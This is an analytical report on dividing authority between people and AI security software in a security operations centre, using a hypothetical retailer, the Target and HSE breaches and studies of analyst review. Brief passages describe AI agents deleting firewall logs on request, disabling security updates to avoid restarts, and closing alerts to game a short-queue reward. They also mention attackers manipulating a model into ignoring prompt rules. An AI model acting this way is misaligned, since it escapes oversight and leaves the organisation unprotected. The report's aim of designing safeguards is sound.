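A cap that resets itself every hour isn't enough, because a faulty rule could still isolate 600 laptops over a 60-hour weekend. Once the software reaches the cap, only a person should be able to restart it. The retailer also needs smaller caps for groups of related systems. Isolating two servers in an hour may be acceptable, unless one is the backup for the other.

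Some software acts on each device without approval from a central system, as antivirus programs generally do, so a central cap can't stop those actions. The nearest equivalent is to release each update to 1% of the devices, wait a few hours and check for an unusual number of detections before releasing it to the rest. This delays protection for the other 99%, so an organisation may reasonably shorten the wait when it knows an attack is under way.

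### Smaller and shorter actions

Software can often take a less drastic step, such as blocking one connection instead of isolating the server, making a user log in again instead of disabling the account, or quarantining a file instead of deleting it. Never letting software remove anything is also risky. The American retailer Target, for example, had switched off its automatic deletion function before its 2013 breach.

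A short block reduces the damage while a person decides. For the payment-server alert with a 30% chance of attack while the shops are open, asking the analyst had an expected cost of about €74,000, including €16,200 for damage during the wait. The software could block the remote-control connection for 15 minutes at a time while it calls the analyst. If this prevents 80% of that damage, and a needless block costs €1,000 because it holds up the administrator's repairs, the expected cost falls to about €62,000.

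The benefit is much larger when the attack is fast. Without the block, an attack that does €900,000 of damage during the wait brings the cost of asking to about €301,000, more than isolating the server immediately. The block reduces the cost of asking to about €107,000, which makes it by far the cheapest choice.

The 80% figure is a guess, and it could be much too high if the intruder has a second way in. The retailer can test it by having its own staff play the intruder. Intruders who are blocked also learn that someone has noticed them, which may lead them to destroy evidence or hurry. This effect is hard to measure, but it matters less when intruders could already do most of the damage within minutes.

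If the block ends after 15 minutes without an answer, an intruder can wait it out, but if it keeps renewing itself, it becomes permanent without anyone having chosen that. A reasonable compromise is to renew it three times and call a different person each time. If each of the four people, including the first one called, has a 50% chance of answering within 15 minutes, the chance that at least one answers is about 94%. The retailer should write down in advance what the software does if nobody answers.

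The affected person can sometimes lift a mistaken block without help from staff. After the November case, Google said it would let more people recover suspended accounts with a code sent by text message. This shortens the wait for people with no contacts at the company, but an intruder who also controls the phone number could use the code to get back in.

### Letting fixed rules decide first

The limits work only if the software can't argue its way around them. They should therefore be in a separate program that checks every request before anything happens, much as Canale's fixed policy determined which alerts the language model could close. For the retailer, the program would ask these questions in order:

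1. Is the target on the protected list?
2. Has the retailer approved this action for this kind of target?
3. Has the software reached its cap?
4. Are the logs behind the verdict still arriving?

The program uses the model's verdict only for requests that pass these checks and sends the rest to a person. An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never isolate the payment server", is a poor substitute for the checks, because the model could fail to follow it or an attacker could manipulate the model into ignoring it.

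Being fixed doesn't make a rule safe. The fixed rule that deleted the shortcuts in 2023 had to identify threats, and what counts as a threat depends on evidence that changes from day to day. It is much easier to determine whether a server is on a list, and staff can check the answer in advance.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, recommends that organisations use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. In one of its examples, an agent that installs security updates has permission to change files almost anywhere. A dishonest employee asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs" in the same request, and the agent does both because its permissions allow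 it. A rule that forbade the agent to touch logs would have protected them however the employee worded the request.

The guide also warns against checking permissions only when the agent starts, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer correct. The retailer's program should check permissions at each request, since a server due to be isolated may have been added to the protected list after the agent started.

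Another of its examples is an agent that has to keep a system running and disables security updates to avoid restarts. A security agent could go wrong in a similar way if the retailer rewarded it for a short queue, because closing alerts would be the easiest way to shorten it.

A strict reading of the advice about low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would keep agents away from the payment server altogether, since even its logs may contain sensitive data. But the agencies don't oppose all automatic responses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends automated responses to attacks on internet-facing services if they are "pre-approved" and "narrowly-scoped". The two documents are easiest to reconcile if an agent investigates using copies of the logs with card numbers removed, and a fixed program controls the few actions that follow.

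Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also lists automated actions without adequate safeguards as one way AI can create new paths for attackers. Attackers could deliberately trigger these actions to cause harm. For example, an intruder who knows that three failed logins disable an account can lock out the whole security team by typing wrong passwords. The protected list and the cap both limit this risk.

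The six agencies also want organisations to begin with lower-risk tasks and expand gradually, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, an Australian government standard, requires kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state. The retailer should test both with many machines at once. A switch that stops new isolations doesn't reconnect laptops the software has already isolated.

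### Scales of autonomy

Designers can also assign authority using the four scales by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. These scales are useful for describing a design, but two actions at the same level can do very different amounts of harm. Microsoft's setting that requires approval only for files in core folders is cruder, but it accounts for the target, and anyone can check whether a file is in one of those folders.

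The framework by Mohsin and colleagues goes further because it considers the trust the machine has earned as well as complexity and risk. They criticise systems that are simply automatic or manual, and they are right that one setting can't suit every task in a security operations centre. Their case study tests an AI assistant in a simulated network, where a mistaken shutdown loses no sales. It can show that the framework is workable, but another organisation still has to work out its own figures for trust, complexity and risk.

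Those numbers are the weak point of any such scale. Suppose the retailer makes its own simple version, with scores from 0 to 10 for complexity, risk and trust. It subtracts the complexity and risk scores each from 10, so that a higher number always favours autonomy, and averages the results with the trust score. A person must approve the action if the average is between 4 and 6. The software acts and a person can stop it if the average is between 6 and 8.

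The security team scores isolating the payment server at 5 for complexity, 9 for risk and 7 for trust. Complexity and risk are subtracted from 10, so the average is that of 5, 1 and 7, which is 4.3, and a person must approve the action. Then the vendor presents excellent test results, and the project's manager raises trust to 10 and lowers complexity to 2. The average rises to 6.3, so the software may now cut off payments in every shop without approval, although the risk score hasn't changed.

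This can happen even when everyone is honest. The vendor's results may be accurate for laptops, and a manager who has watched the software work for months may sincerely believe the task is simple. But both have reasons to prefer a higher level of autonomy, and neither would pay for the lost sales.

The retailer can reduce the problem by having each number set by someone who has evidence for it. The head of the shops should estimate the cost of a needless shutdown. The complexity score could be based on how often senior analysts disagree about that kind of case. The trust score should be based on the retailer's own tests, using the highest miss rate still compatible with the results. After 12 test attacks on payment servers without a miss, that rate is 22%, so no vendor demonstration could justify a perfect trust score.

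Even when the numbers are reliable, a high risk should set a limit on autonomy that no amount of trust can raise. This is why the highest of the three grades decides in the procedure above. That procedure also needs estimates, but the retailer can check one like "under 15 minutes" by timing it.

### Authority over the payment-server alert

At 2:50 in the morning, the software has an alert with a 30% chance of being an attack. It checks the change calendar and finds no maintenance booked. The server and the administrator are both on the protected list, so the software may not disable the administrator's account. It may block the remote-control connection for 15 minutes, because the retailer has approved that step for this server. It then phones the analyst, who calls the administrator on a number already on file.

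The machine may also isolate the server without asking, but only when the shops are shut. Isolating at once then costs about €28,000, compared with about €48,000 for a short block and a call to the analyst. While the shops are open, the block and the call cost much less than immediate isolation.

A high grade still means a person has to decide, but a manager can decide in advance, in writing and for stated conditions. The retailer's manager could approve isolation while the shops are shut if both detection rules match and the calendar shows no maintenance. The approval should end at 5 a.m., so that someone has time to reconnect the server before the shops open. It should apply only after staff have practised reconnecting the server, because a recovery as slow as Railway's would leave the shops unable to take payments in the morning.

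The table gives the authority for each action.

| Action | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar and logs | Software | It can't change them |
| Phone the analyst | Software | It calls someone else if there is no answer |
| Block the remote-control connection | Software | 15 minutes, with up to three renewals |
| Isolate a laptop | Software | Ten an hour across the company; only a person can restart it after that |
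| Quarantine a file on a laptop | Software | It keeps a copy and never removes a file that Windows needs |
| Close a laptop alert | Software | It has passed tests on that kind of alert, and audits continue |
| Isolate the payment server, shops shut | A manager, in advance | Until 5 a.m., once a night |
| Isolate the payment server, shops open | A person, at the time | The block stays in place during the call |
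| Disable the administrator's account | A person, at the time | A second administrator has access |
| Close a payment-server alert | A person, at the time | The person has seen the original records |
| Delete files or wipe a disk | A person, at the time | Staff have saved a copy first |

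## When waiting for a person does the damage

Four of the eleven actions in the retailer's table wait for a person to decide at the time. An attack can continue during each wait, and sometimes nobody decides. At the American retailer Target in 2013 and at Ireland's health service in 2021, detection software raised alerts days before most of the damage. The software could have deleted or blocked some of the attackers' tools, but both organisations had left that to people.

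### Target's unanswered alerts

In November 2013, criminals got into Target's network, reportedly with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put malware on the tills that copied card numbers as customers paid. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, reconstructs the attack from press accounts and expert analyses. Symantec's antivirus software flagged an internal server around 28 November. On 30 November the attackers installed more malware on that server to send the card numbers out of the network, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. Target's detection product, made by FireEye, raised an urgent alert each time.

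The attackers began moving the data out on 2 December, so Target's staff had about two days in which removing the malware might have prevented the theft. Each later day of delay let the attackers take more card numbers. The staff didn't react, and Target learned of the breach from the US Department of Justice on 12 December.

The FireEye product could delete malware automatically. *Target ignored its own warning system* (Dissent, 2014) quotes a Reuters article reporting that Target's security team had switched this function off before the attack, according to two people who had audited the product's role and spoke to Bloomberg. Experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers also switched it off, because the product was known for mistaking harmless data for malware, which could halt email and web traffic.

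That is a reasonable defence of the setting, but it doesn't excuse what followed, because once Target had switched the function off, a person had to do the same job in time. A narrower setting, if the product allowed one, might have avoided the problem by removing files from the servers behind the tills, where a mistake wouldn't stop anyone's email, and only raising alerts elsewhere.

The alert had the generic name "malware.binary". The Senate staff suggest that Target's team could have taken it for a false positive if the product raised alarms often, but the Senate staff had no count of Target's alerts. According to Dissent, hackers at Neiman Marcus, another American retailer, set off almost 60,000 alarms, which employees ignored because they thought they were false.

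The thieves took about 40 million card numbers from Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee gives no figure for the financial loss. The malware on the tills was a version of a program that sold for about $2,000 on criminal forums.

### Ireland's health service

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services and had more than 70,000 computers and other devices in 2021. On 18 March that year, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, describes what happened next.

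On 31 March, antivirus software on the employee's computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, tools that ransomware groups commonly use to control machines and steal passwords. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the commands and let them run. The attacker then did little until 7 May, when they broke into the HSE's servers. The antivirus software found Cobalt Strike on six servers that day and on several more over the next few days, but it was only monitoring those too.

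Nobody at the HSE picked up these alerts until a security supplier emailed about two servers on 12 May. Staff ran scans in response. The next day the supplier wrote that threats on at least 16 systems had gone unhandled since 7 May, and the security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. At about 1 a.m. on 14 May, the attacker ran ransomware, which encrypts files so their owner can't use them.

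People read the supplier's emails and acted on them, so alert fatigue doesn't explain what happened. PwC found that they lacked the expertise to see how serious the alerts were. The HSE had about 15 cybersecurity staff, most of them with a general IT background, and nobody used its contract for emergency help from outside specialists. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), an outside firm watched the antivirus alerts from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., with someone on call at other times. The HSE's design relied on people to do all the blocking, but it didn't provide enough people with the right skills.

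There was also little reason to leave the first alert to a person. A password-stealing tool on an ordinary employee's computer has few harmless explanations, and blocking it there would have disrupted very little of the HSE's work. Blocking might not have removed the attacker, who already had access to the computer, but it would have taken away two of their tools 44 days before the ransomware.

Two other organisations connected to the HSE's network received alerts about the same attacker and acted on them within about a day.

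| | HSE | Beaumont Hospital | Department of Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets in | 18 March | 11 May | 11 May |
| Alerts | 31 March, then from 7 May | 11–12 May | 13 May |
| Response before 14 May | Scans and restarts | Outside specialists, new passwords for 4,500 accounts, firewall changes | Outside specialists, a new security tool on most systems |
| Ransomware | Encrypted about 80% of systems, by management's estimate | Blocked before it ran | Blocked on most systems |
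| Reported cost | €51 million in 2021 | €512,000 | About €975,000 |

The HSE was much larger than the other two, so the costs aren't directly comparable. Still, PwC concluded that a similar response would probably have prevented the widespread encryption.

Beaumont had warned the HSE on 12 May that malicious activity seemed to be coming from the HSE's servers. The HSE investigated and decided that the attack was coming from Beaumont. Another hospital, which PwC doesn't name, asked its security supplier whether Cobalt Strike alerts were a concern. The supplier said the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. But the software had failed to quarantine the files, and the ransomware hit that hospital too.

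The €51 million consists of €37 million in running costs and €14 million in capital spending. It leaves out the extra hours staff worked and the costs of hospitals that the HSE funds but doesn't run. The HSE also expected to spend about €657 million over seven years on better security, much of which it needed anyway. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres. Restoring 99% of applications took 130 days, and would probably have taken much longer if the attacker hadn't released a decryption tool.

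Delay also made containment more disruptive. On 7 May the alerts concerned six servers. A week later, staff disconnected the entire health network and shut down every HSE system, including those the ransomware hadn't touched. PwC judged that this was by then the most practical option.

### How a queue outgrows its analyst

The HSE had too little expertise, but many security teams have too many alerts. Suppose the retailer's analyst needs six minutes per alert on average, and so can handle ten an hour. If 12 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by two an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 16 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait 96 minutes. After a week of such shifts around the clock, 336 are waiting, and the wait is almost 34 hours. The wait will keep growing until fewer alerts arrive, more people read them or each one takes less time.

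Waits become long well before that point, because alerts arrive in bunches and some take much longer to handle than others. The table applies a standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying handling times, to one analyst who reads alerts in order of arrival. The last column uses 29 minutes because CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, found that criminals in 2025 took that long on average to get from the first system they entered to a second.

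| Alerts per hour | Share of the analyst's time in use | Average wait | Share that wait over 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | 4% |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 30% |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 56% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes | 75% |
| 12 | Over 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually all |

Going from eight alerts an hour to nine would more than double the average wait, though a manager who sees the analyst idle for a fifth of the night may think there is room for more work.

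At 12 alerts an hour, a second analyst would cut the average wait to about three minutes. Letting software close a third of the alerts would cut the wait to 24 minutes and risk missing attacks. Software is probably still cheaper than a second night shift, but the retailer should compare the two before it gives software any authority.

Sorting the queue helps the most urgent alerts. If one alert every two hours concerns the payment server and the analyst always takes those first, those alerts wait only about six minutes, even at 12 alerts an hour. The rest wait longer, and the analyst may never read those at the bottom. The sorting also has to be right, which is hard when an alert about stolen card numbers has a name like "malware.binary".

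Few teams let a queue grow forever. Instead, they leave some alerts unread, between 28% and 63% in the surveys described earlier. If those teams were working at full capacity, they were receiving 1.4 to 2.7 times as many alerts as they could investigate.

Analysts can also speed up. If the retailer's analyst spends three minutes on each alert instead of six, capacity doubles to 20 an hour and the backlog disappears, but the verdicts may get worse without the manager noticing. Suppose the analyst's error rate rises from 10% to 40%. For a payment-server alert with a 30% chance of being an attack, the expected cost of asking the analyst rises from about €74,000 to €243,000, nearly as much as the €280,000 cost of isolating the server immediately.

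### How fast attacks move

CrowdStrike's 29-minute average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest case took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of the attacker's first access.

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, which may deploy ransomware. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. But a hand-off isn't yet damage, and the pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant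 finds*.

Other attackers are slow. Mandiant reports that the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long-term espionage and North Koreans who got hired as IT workers.

CrowdStrike and Mandiant sell detection or response services, and their figures come from the intrusions they happened to see. The figures are good evidence that some attacks leave no time for a person to respond, but they don't show how common such attacks are among the alerts a retailer receives.

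At Target, two days passed between the first FireEye alert and the first loss of data. At the HSE, ransomware came a week after the first server alerts. Beaumont's response suggests that in both cases a competent person who responded the same day could have prevented most of the harm. Giving a machine the authority to act would have helped, but so would giving a person the job of reading the alerts and the power to act on them.

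### A model in which full review catches fewer attacks

In the September 2026 model by Aljumaily and colleagues, reviewing all alerts instead of 12% of them lowers detection from 97.1% to 88.5%. This seems to be a general argument against reviewing everything.

All the inputs are assumptions, including the three detectors' combined detection rate of 98.4% and the reviewer's 90%. The model calculates detection as

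98.4% × [share reviewed × 90% + share not reviewed × 100%].

The result comes from the 100% at the end, which assumes that software stops every attack it flags if no person reviews the alert. A reviewer who sometimes dismisses a real attack can then only reduce the number of attacks stopped. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption causes the fall in detection. The table uses lower success rates instead.

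| Attacks stopped when nobody reviews the alert | Detection with 12% reviewed | Detection with 100% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 89% |
| 90% | 89% | 89% |
| 50% | 54% | 89% |
| 0% | 11% | 89% |

More review lowers detection only if the software acting alone does better than the reviewer. At Target and the HSE, alerts had no effect unless a person acted on them. The last row therefore describes these two cases best, and more review would have caught far more attacks.

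The model also leaves out time. It counts an attack as caught even if the reviewer reads the alert a week later. Suppose nine alerts arrive an hour, the retailer's analyst reviews them all, and any attack whose alert waits more than 29 minutes succeeds. Because 56% of alerts wait longer than that, detection falls from 89% to about 39%. Full review can therefore be a bad policy because of delay, which is a different reason from the one in the model.

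### The case for more machine authority

Supporters of more autonomy mainly argue that people respond too slowly. Francis deSousa, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, told a security conference in March 2026 that a human in the loop is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack" (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*). According to an article published by AFCEA, an American association for military communications, most security operations centres still require manual approval before anyone isolates a compromised server, and during an autonomous attack a 20-minute wait leaves time for the whole network to collapse.

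The second argument is about volume. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) wants to take AI "off the leash" so that it can find and repair attacks at machine speed. Elsewhere, Aubley says that attackers wear down security teams with endless alerts and that defenders should respond without a human in the loop. Aubley runs Sevii, a company that sells autonomous defence.

Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, makes a third argument that depends less on attackers' speed. Smith points out that companies already trust technical controls more than controls that rely on human behaviour, and that checking a machine's actions all day is boring. Smith wants people to supervise the system as a whole instead of approving each step.

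These are serious arguments, but the speed claims are sometimes exaggerated. DeSousa said that the time attackers need to spread had fallen from over ten minutes to under 30 seconds. CrowdStrike's average was 29 minutes, and its fastest case was 27 seconds. PayPal's practice is also more cautious than the rhetoric. Its security chief, Shaun Khalfan, told the conference that PayPal removes people from the response when it has "100% certainty" that a pattern is harmful. Any detector would need a record of past results to support that claim, but the policy does exclude ambiguous cases.

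### The replies

The most detailed reply is *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017. Fast automated attacks are decades old. In 2003 the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. CrowdStrike's times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared, so AI may not be the cause. MalwareTech adds that few criminals use AI to run whole intrusions. That could change quickly, and a defence has to deal with a fast attack whether or not AI made it fast.

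The stronger part of the reply concerns delays after the verdict. In many organisations the security team can't contain an attack itself and has to wait while other departments discuss what to do. MalwareTech points out that the 29 minutes have to cover everything from the first alert to containment, so if containment alone takes 30 minutes, even an instant verdict comes too late.

Suppose an alert waits 24 minutes in the retailer's queue, and the analyst takes six minutes to judge it. A manager then takes 20 minutes to approve the response, and staff need ten minutes to carry it out.

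| Change | Minutes from alert to containment |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Software gives the verdict in one minute | 31 |
| The manager approves the response in advance | 40 |
| The manager approves in advance, and urgent alerts go first | 22 |
| Software gives the verdict, and the manager approves in advance | 11 |

Faster verdicts alone would still leave the retailer slower than the average attacker. With advance approval and a sorted queue, the analyst can still make the decision and finish in 22 minutes. Neither change would stop an attacker who spreads in 27 seconds. To stop that attacker, the software needs authority to take a small step immediately, such as the 15-minute block, while a person judges the case.

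SecurityWeek published a similar compromise that keeps a human in the loop by default but lets software contain an attack in the first few seconds, within limits and with a clear hand-off to people. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at a conference that August also wanted AI in defence with human oversight of high-risk actions.

Supervising software without approving each action works only if the supervisors can stop it. In early results from a poll by ISACA, a professional association, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident (*RSA 2026*, 2026). Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour. In an hour, software with a faulty rule could cut off 600 laptops if it isolated ten a minute. An organisation that replaces approval with a veto should first measure how long the veto takes.

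MalwareTech would rather limit what attackers can use, for example by removing unnecessary administrator rights and changing stolen passwords at once. These measures would help however authority is divided between people and software. But the advice on passwords also supports some automation, because MalwareTech says that password-theft alerts almost always indicate plainly malicious activity and that organisations waste time checking them for false positives.

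### Signs of an over-human design

An organisation can look for these signs in its own records before an attack reveals them.

| Sign | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Old alerts in the queue | The age of the oldest unread alert and the wait for the slowest tenth, since an average can hide both |
| Protections left in monitor mode | How many only record threats, for how long, and who decided that |
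| Approvals given in seconds | The share given faster than anyone could open the original records |
| Repeated alerts with no owner | How often the same tool appears on several machines before a named person takes the case |
| Slow action after a verdict | The time between a malicious verdict and containment |
| Slower responses out of hours | The wait at 3 a.m. compared with the wait at 3 p.m. |

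None of these is proof. Approvals given in seconds may be correct if the cases are clear, but then the software could probably handle those cases alone. Monitor mode is right for a new rule that might block legitimate work, which is what Target's peers feared, but it becomes dangerous when the trial ends and nobody changes the setting. The retailer should therefore set an end date for each protection in monitor mode. By that date, a named person must either turn on blocking or write down why not and who will respond to the alerts instead.

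## Making human review a real check

An analyst can read every alert on time and still add little to the software's verdict. The earlier calculations assumed that the retailer's analyst is wrong 10% of the time, regardless of the verdict the analyst sees first. Experiments suggest that the error rate can be several times higher when that verdict is wrong, and higher still after a long run of routine approvals.

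### Why a person may add little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and to look less hard for evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that this bias leads people to follow bad advice and to overlook problems the machine didn't flag.

The bias is worse when correcting the AI takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In a security operations centre, an analyst can often agree with the software in one click but has to investigate to disagree.

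Rare threats are also easy to miss. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes this mainly to drifting attention. Reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of the software's mistakes as it improves and those mistakes become rarer.

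Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. A majority vote amplifies whichever answer most reviewers tend to give. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of attacks, their majority misses about 3%, but if each misses 60%, the majority misses about 65%. Letting any one reviewer escalate a case avoids this, although it produces more false alarms.

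People also lose skills they don't use. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the easy work and leave people whatever they couldn't automate. But people stay skilled by doing the easy work, so automation removes the practice that the hard cases require. If the retailer's software closes 19 of every 20 alerts about administrators, the analyst gets a twentieth as much practice, all of it on the strangest cases. AI help may also hide the loss. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood a lot but learned the least.

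Blaming the reviewer doesn't fix these problems. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* reports a survey in which half of the organisations hold the human decision-maker accountable when an AI mistake causes a security failure, and 18% haven't clearly assigned responsibility. An analyst who has 30 seconds per request and no right to delay can do little to prevent a bad approval, even if they are held accountable for it.

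*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found that the security staff it studied worried more about over-reliance on language models than about the models making things up. Many were willing to adopt the models anyway, citing competitive pressure.

### The Microsoft phishing trial

Microsoft sells an AI agent that judges whether emails reported by employees are phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or running malware. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested how the agent affects the analysts who work with it. Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 participants were professional analysts from outside the company.

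Each analyst judged 25 real emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the text of the message and safe copies of any attachments. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and spotting an attack earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless email. Bono divided the analysts at random:

- 52 saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- 56 saw the AI's verdict and a short explanation, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue.
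- 59 got the emails in the AI's order but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes. Every queue contained one attack that the agent supposedly called harmless and one harmless email that it supposedly called malicious, each with a plausible explanation. The other 23 verdicts were correct. As a result, 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts were right (precision), and it flagged 80% of the attacks (recall). Both figures are close to what Microsoft measures on large samples.

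The table compares the analysts who saw the verdicts with those who worked without AI.

| Email | AI's verdict | Called malicious by analysts who saw the verdict | Called malicious by analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Attack | Not malicious (planted) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | 54% | 48% |

The second row shows automation bias. Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of those attacks, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. In the third row, the same influence helped, because a correct benign verdict prevented many false alarms.

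Bono found that analysts didn't automatically accept malicious verdicts. They were about as likely as the control group to be wrong about the planted false alarm, and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about benign verdicts because each person saw only one such false alarm, so the six-point difference in error rates is compatible with anything from about 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more. Analysts also accepted the false alarm more than half the time, so they weren't a strong check even if the AI didn't mislead them.

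Analysts who review only the emails the AI flags find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without the AI if it makes no mistakes, and about five times as many if its precision and recall are 80%. Most of this gain comes from skipping the emails the AI labels harmless. Bono compared the second and third groups and attributes only about a fifth of the gain to the AI's verdicts and explanations.

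### Should people recheck benign verdicts?

Microsoft's agent already closes emails without human review when it classifies them as benign. Bono concludes that this is the right design because analysts who see a benign verdict tend to agree with it, so their review adds little protection.

To test that conclusion, suppose a company receives 1,000 reported emails and 118 are malicious, the same rate as in Microsoft's collection. With 80% precision and recall, the AI flags 118 emails, of which 94 are attacks and 24 are harmless. It labels the other 882 harmless, but 24 of them are attacks. Analysts who review only the flagged emails confirm about 83 attacks. In the trial, analysts without AI found 79% of attacks, which would be about 93 here, but the trial was too small to show that this difference was real.

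People could recheck the 882 benign verdicts in two ways. The table applies the error rates from the trial.

| Recheck of 882 benign verdicts | Analyst time | Attacks recovered, out of 24 | New false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the AI's verdict visible | About 26 hours | 13 | 120 |
| With the AI's verdict hidden | About 35 hours | 20 | 300 |

The hours are based on 1.8 minutes per email with the verdict visible and 2.4 minutes with it hidden. Bono labels these times as seconds, but two seconds is too short to open several files, and the figures match the trial's totals for 25 emails only if both are in minutes.

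A recheck is worth the money only if missed attacks cost enough. Suppose an analyst costs €60 an hour and each false alarm costs €20 to sort out. Rechecking with the verdict visible then costs about €4,000, or €310 for each attack recovered. Hiding the verdict raises the total to about €8,100 and recovers seven more attacks, at roughly €600 for each additional one. The company should skip the recheck if a missed phishing email costs less than €310 on average, show the verdict if it costs between €310 and €600, and hide it above that.

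Most missed phishing emails probably cost nothing, particularly since someone was suspicious enough to report them. But if one in 1,000 leads to a €1,000,000 breach, the average miss costs €1,000 and the hidden recheck is worth the money. If only one in 10,000 does, the average is €100 and Bono's conclusion holds.

The hidden recheck may work less well in practice than in this example, because Bono's planted misses were attacks that the real agent had recognised. An email that deceives the agent may also be harder for people to catch, in which case they would recover fewer than 20. Even so, the trial is evidence against showing people the verdict before they recheck it, not against rechecking itself, since analysts who saw no verdict caught 83% of the same attacks.

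A company can also recheck only the emails where a miss would be expensive. If 100 of the 882 emails went to people who can approve payments, a hidden recheck of them would take four hours. At the rates above, it would cost about €415 per attack recovered, which is easy to justify if one of those attacks could redirect a supplier's payment.

### Experiments with more favourable results

*Beyond the Hype* (2025), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, reports clearer benefits from AI. The alliance randomly assigned 148 security staff to investigate two alerts with or without an agent from Dropzone AI. Those with the agent finished 45% to 61% faster. Dropzone AI is a corporate member that supports the project, though the alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

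The accuracy results are harder to interpret. The alliance says AI-assisted analysts were 22% and 29% more accurate on the two alerts. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives their accuracy as 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second, which are improvements of 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures may use different scoring methods. Both alerts needed a person to confirm a malicious finding, and neither account mentions the AI giving a wrong answer. The study is therefore better evidence of how much a correct AI helps analysts than of whether they notice when it is wrong.

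People can improve an AI's work when they have the original material and have to produce something themselves. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of 50 real incidents at Google, with 18 of the company's security analysts. The AI's summaries left out important details in 35% of comparisons and contained errors in 42%. When analysts edited an AI draft, reviewers preferred the result to the original human summary in 77% of comparisons and preferred the original in 11%. The model dates from 2024, so current ones probably make fewer errors. Reviewers' preferences also don't measure accuracy, but the editors had the full investigation record, which a night analyst approving a one-line request lacks.

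Reviewers need to know what to look for as well as have access to the evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault. An analyst who checks for an intrusion by confirming that the payment server still works makes the same mistake, because an intruder would leave it working.

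### Approval by habit

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, much as security software might ask before it isolates a server. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the AI company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

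The company also ran an experiment in which an outside research firm paid 1,053 people to work with the agent. At some point in each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

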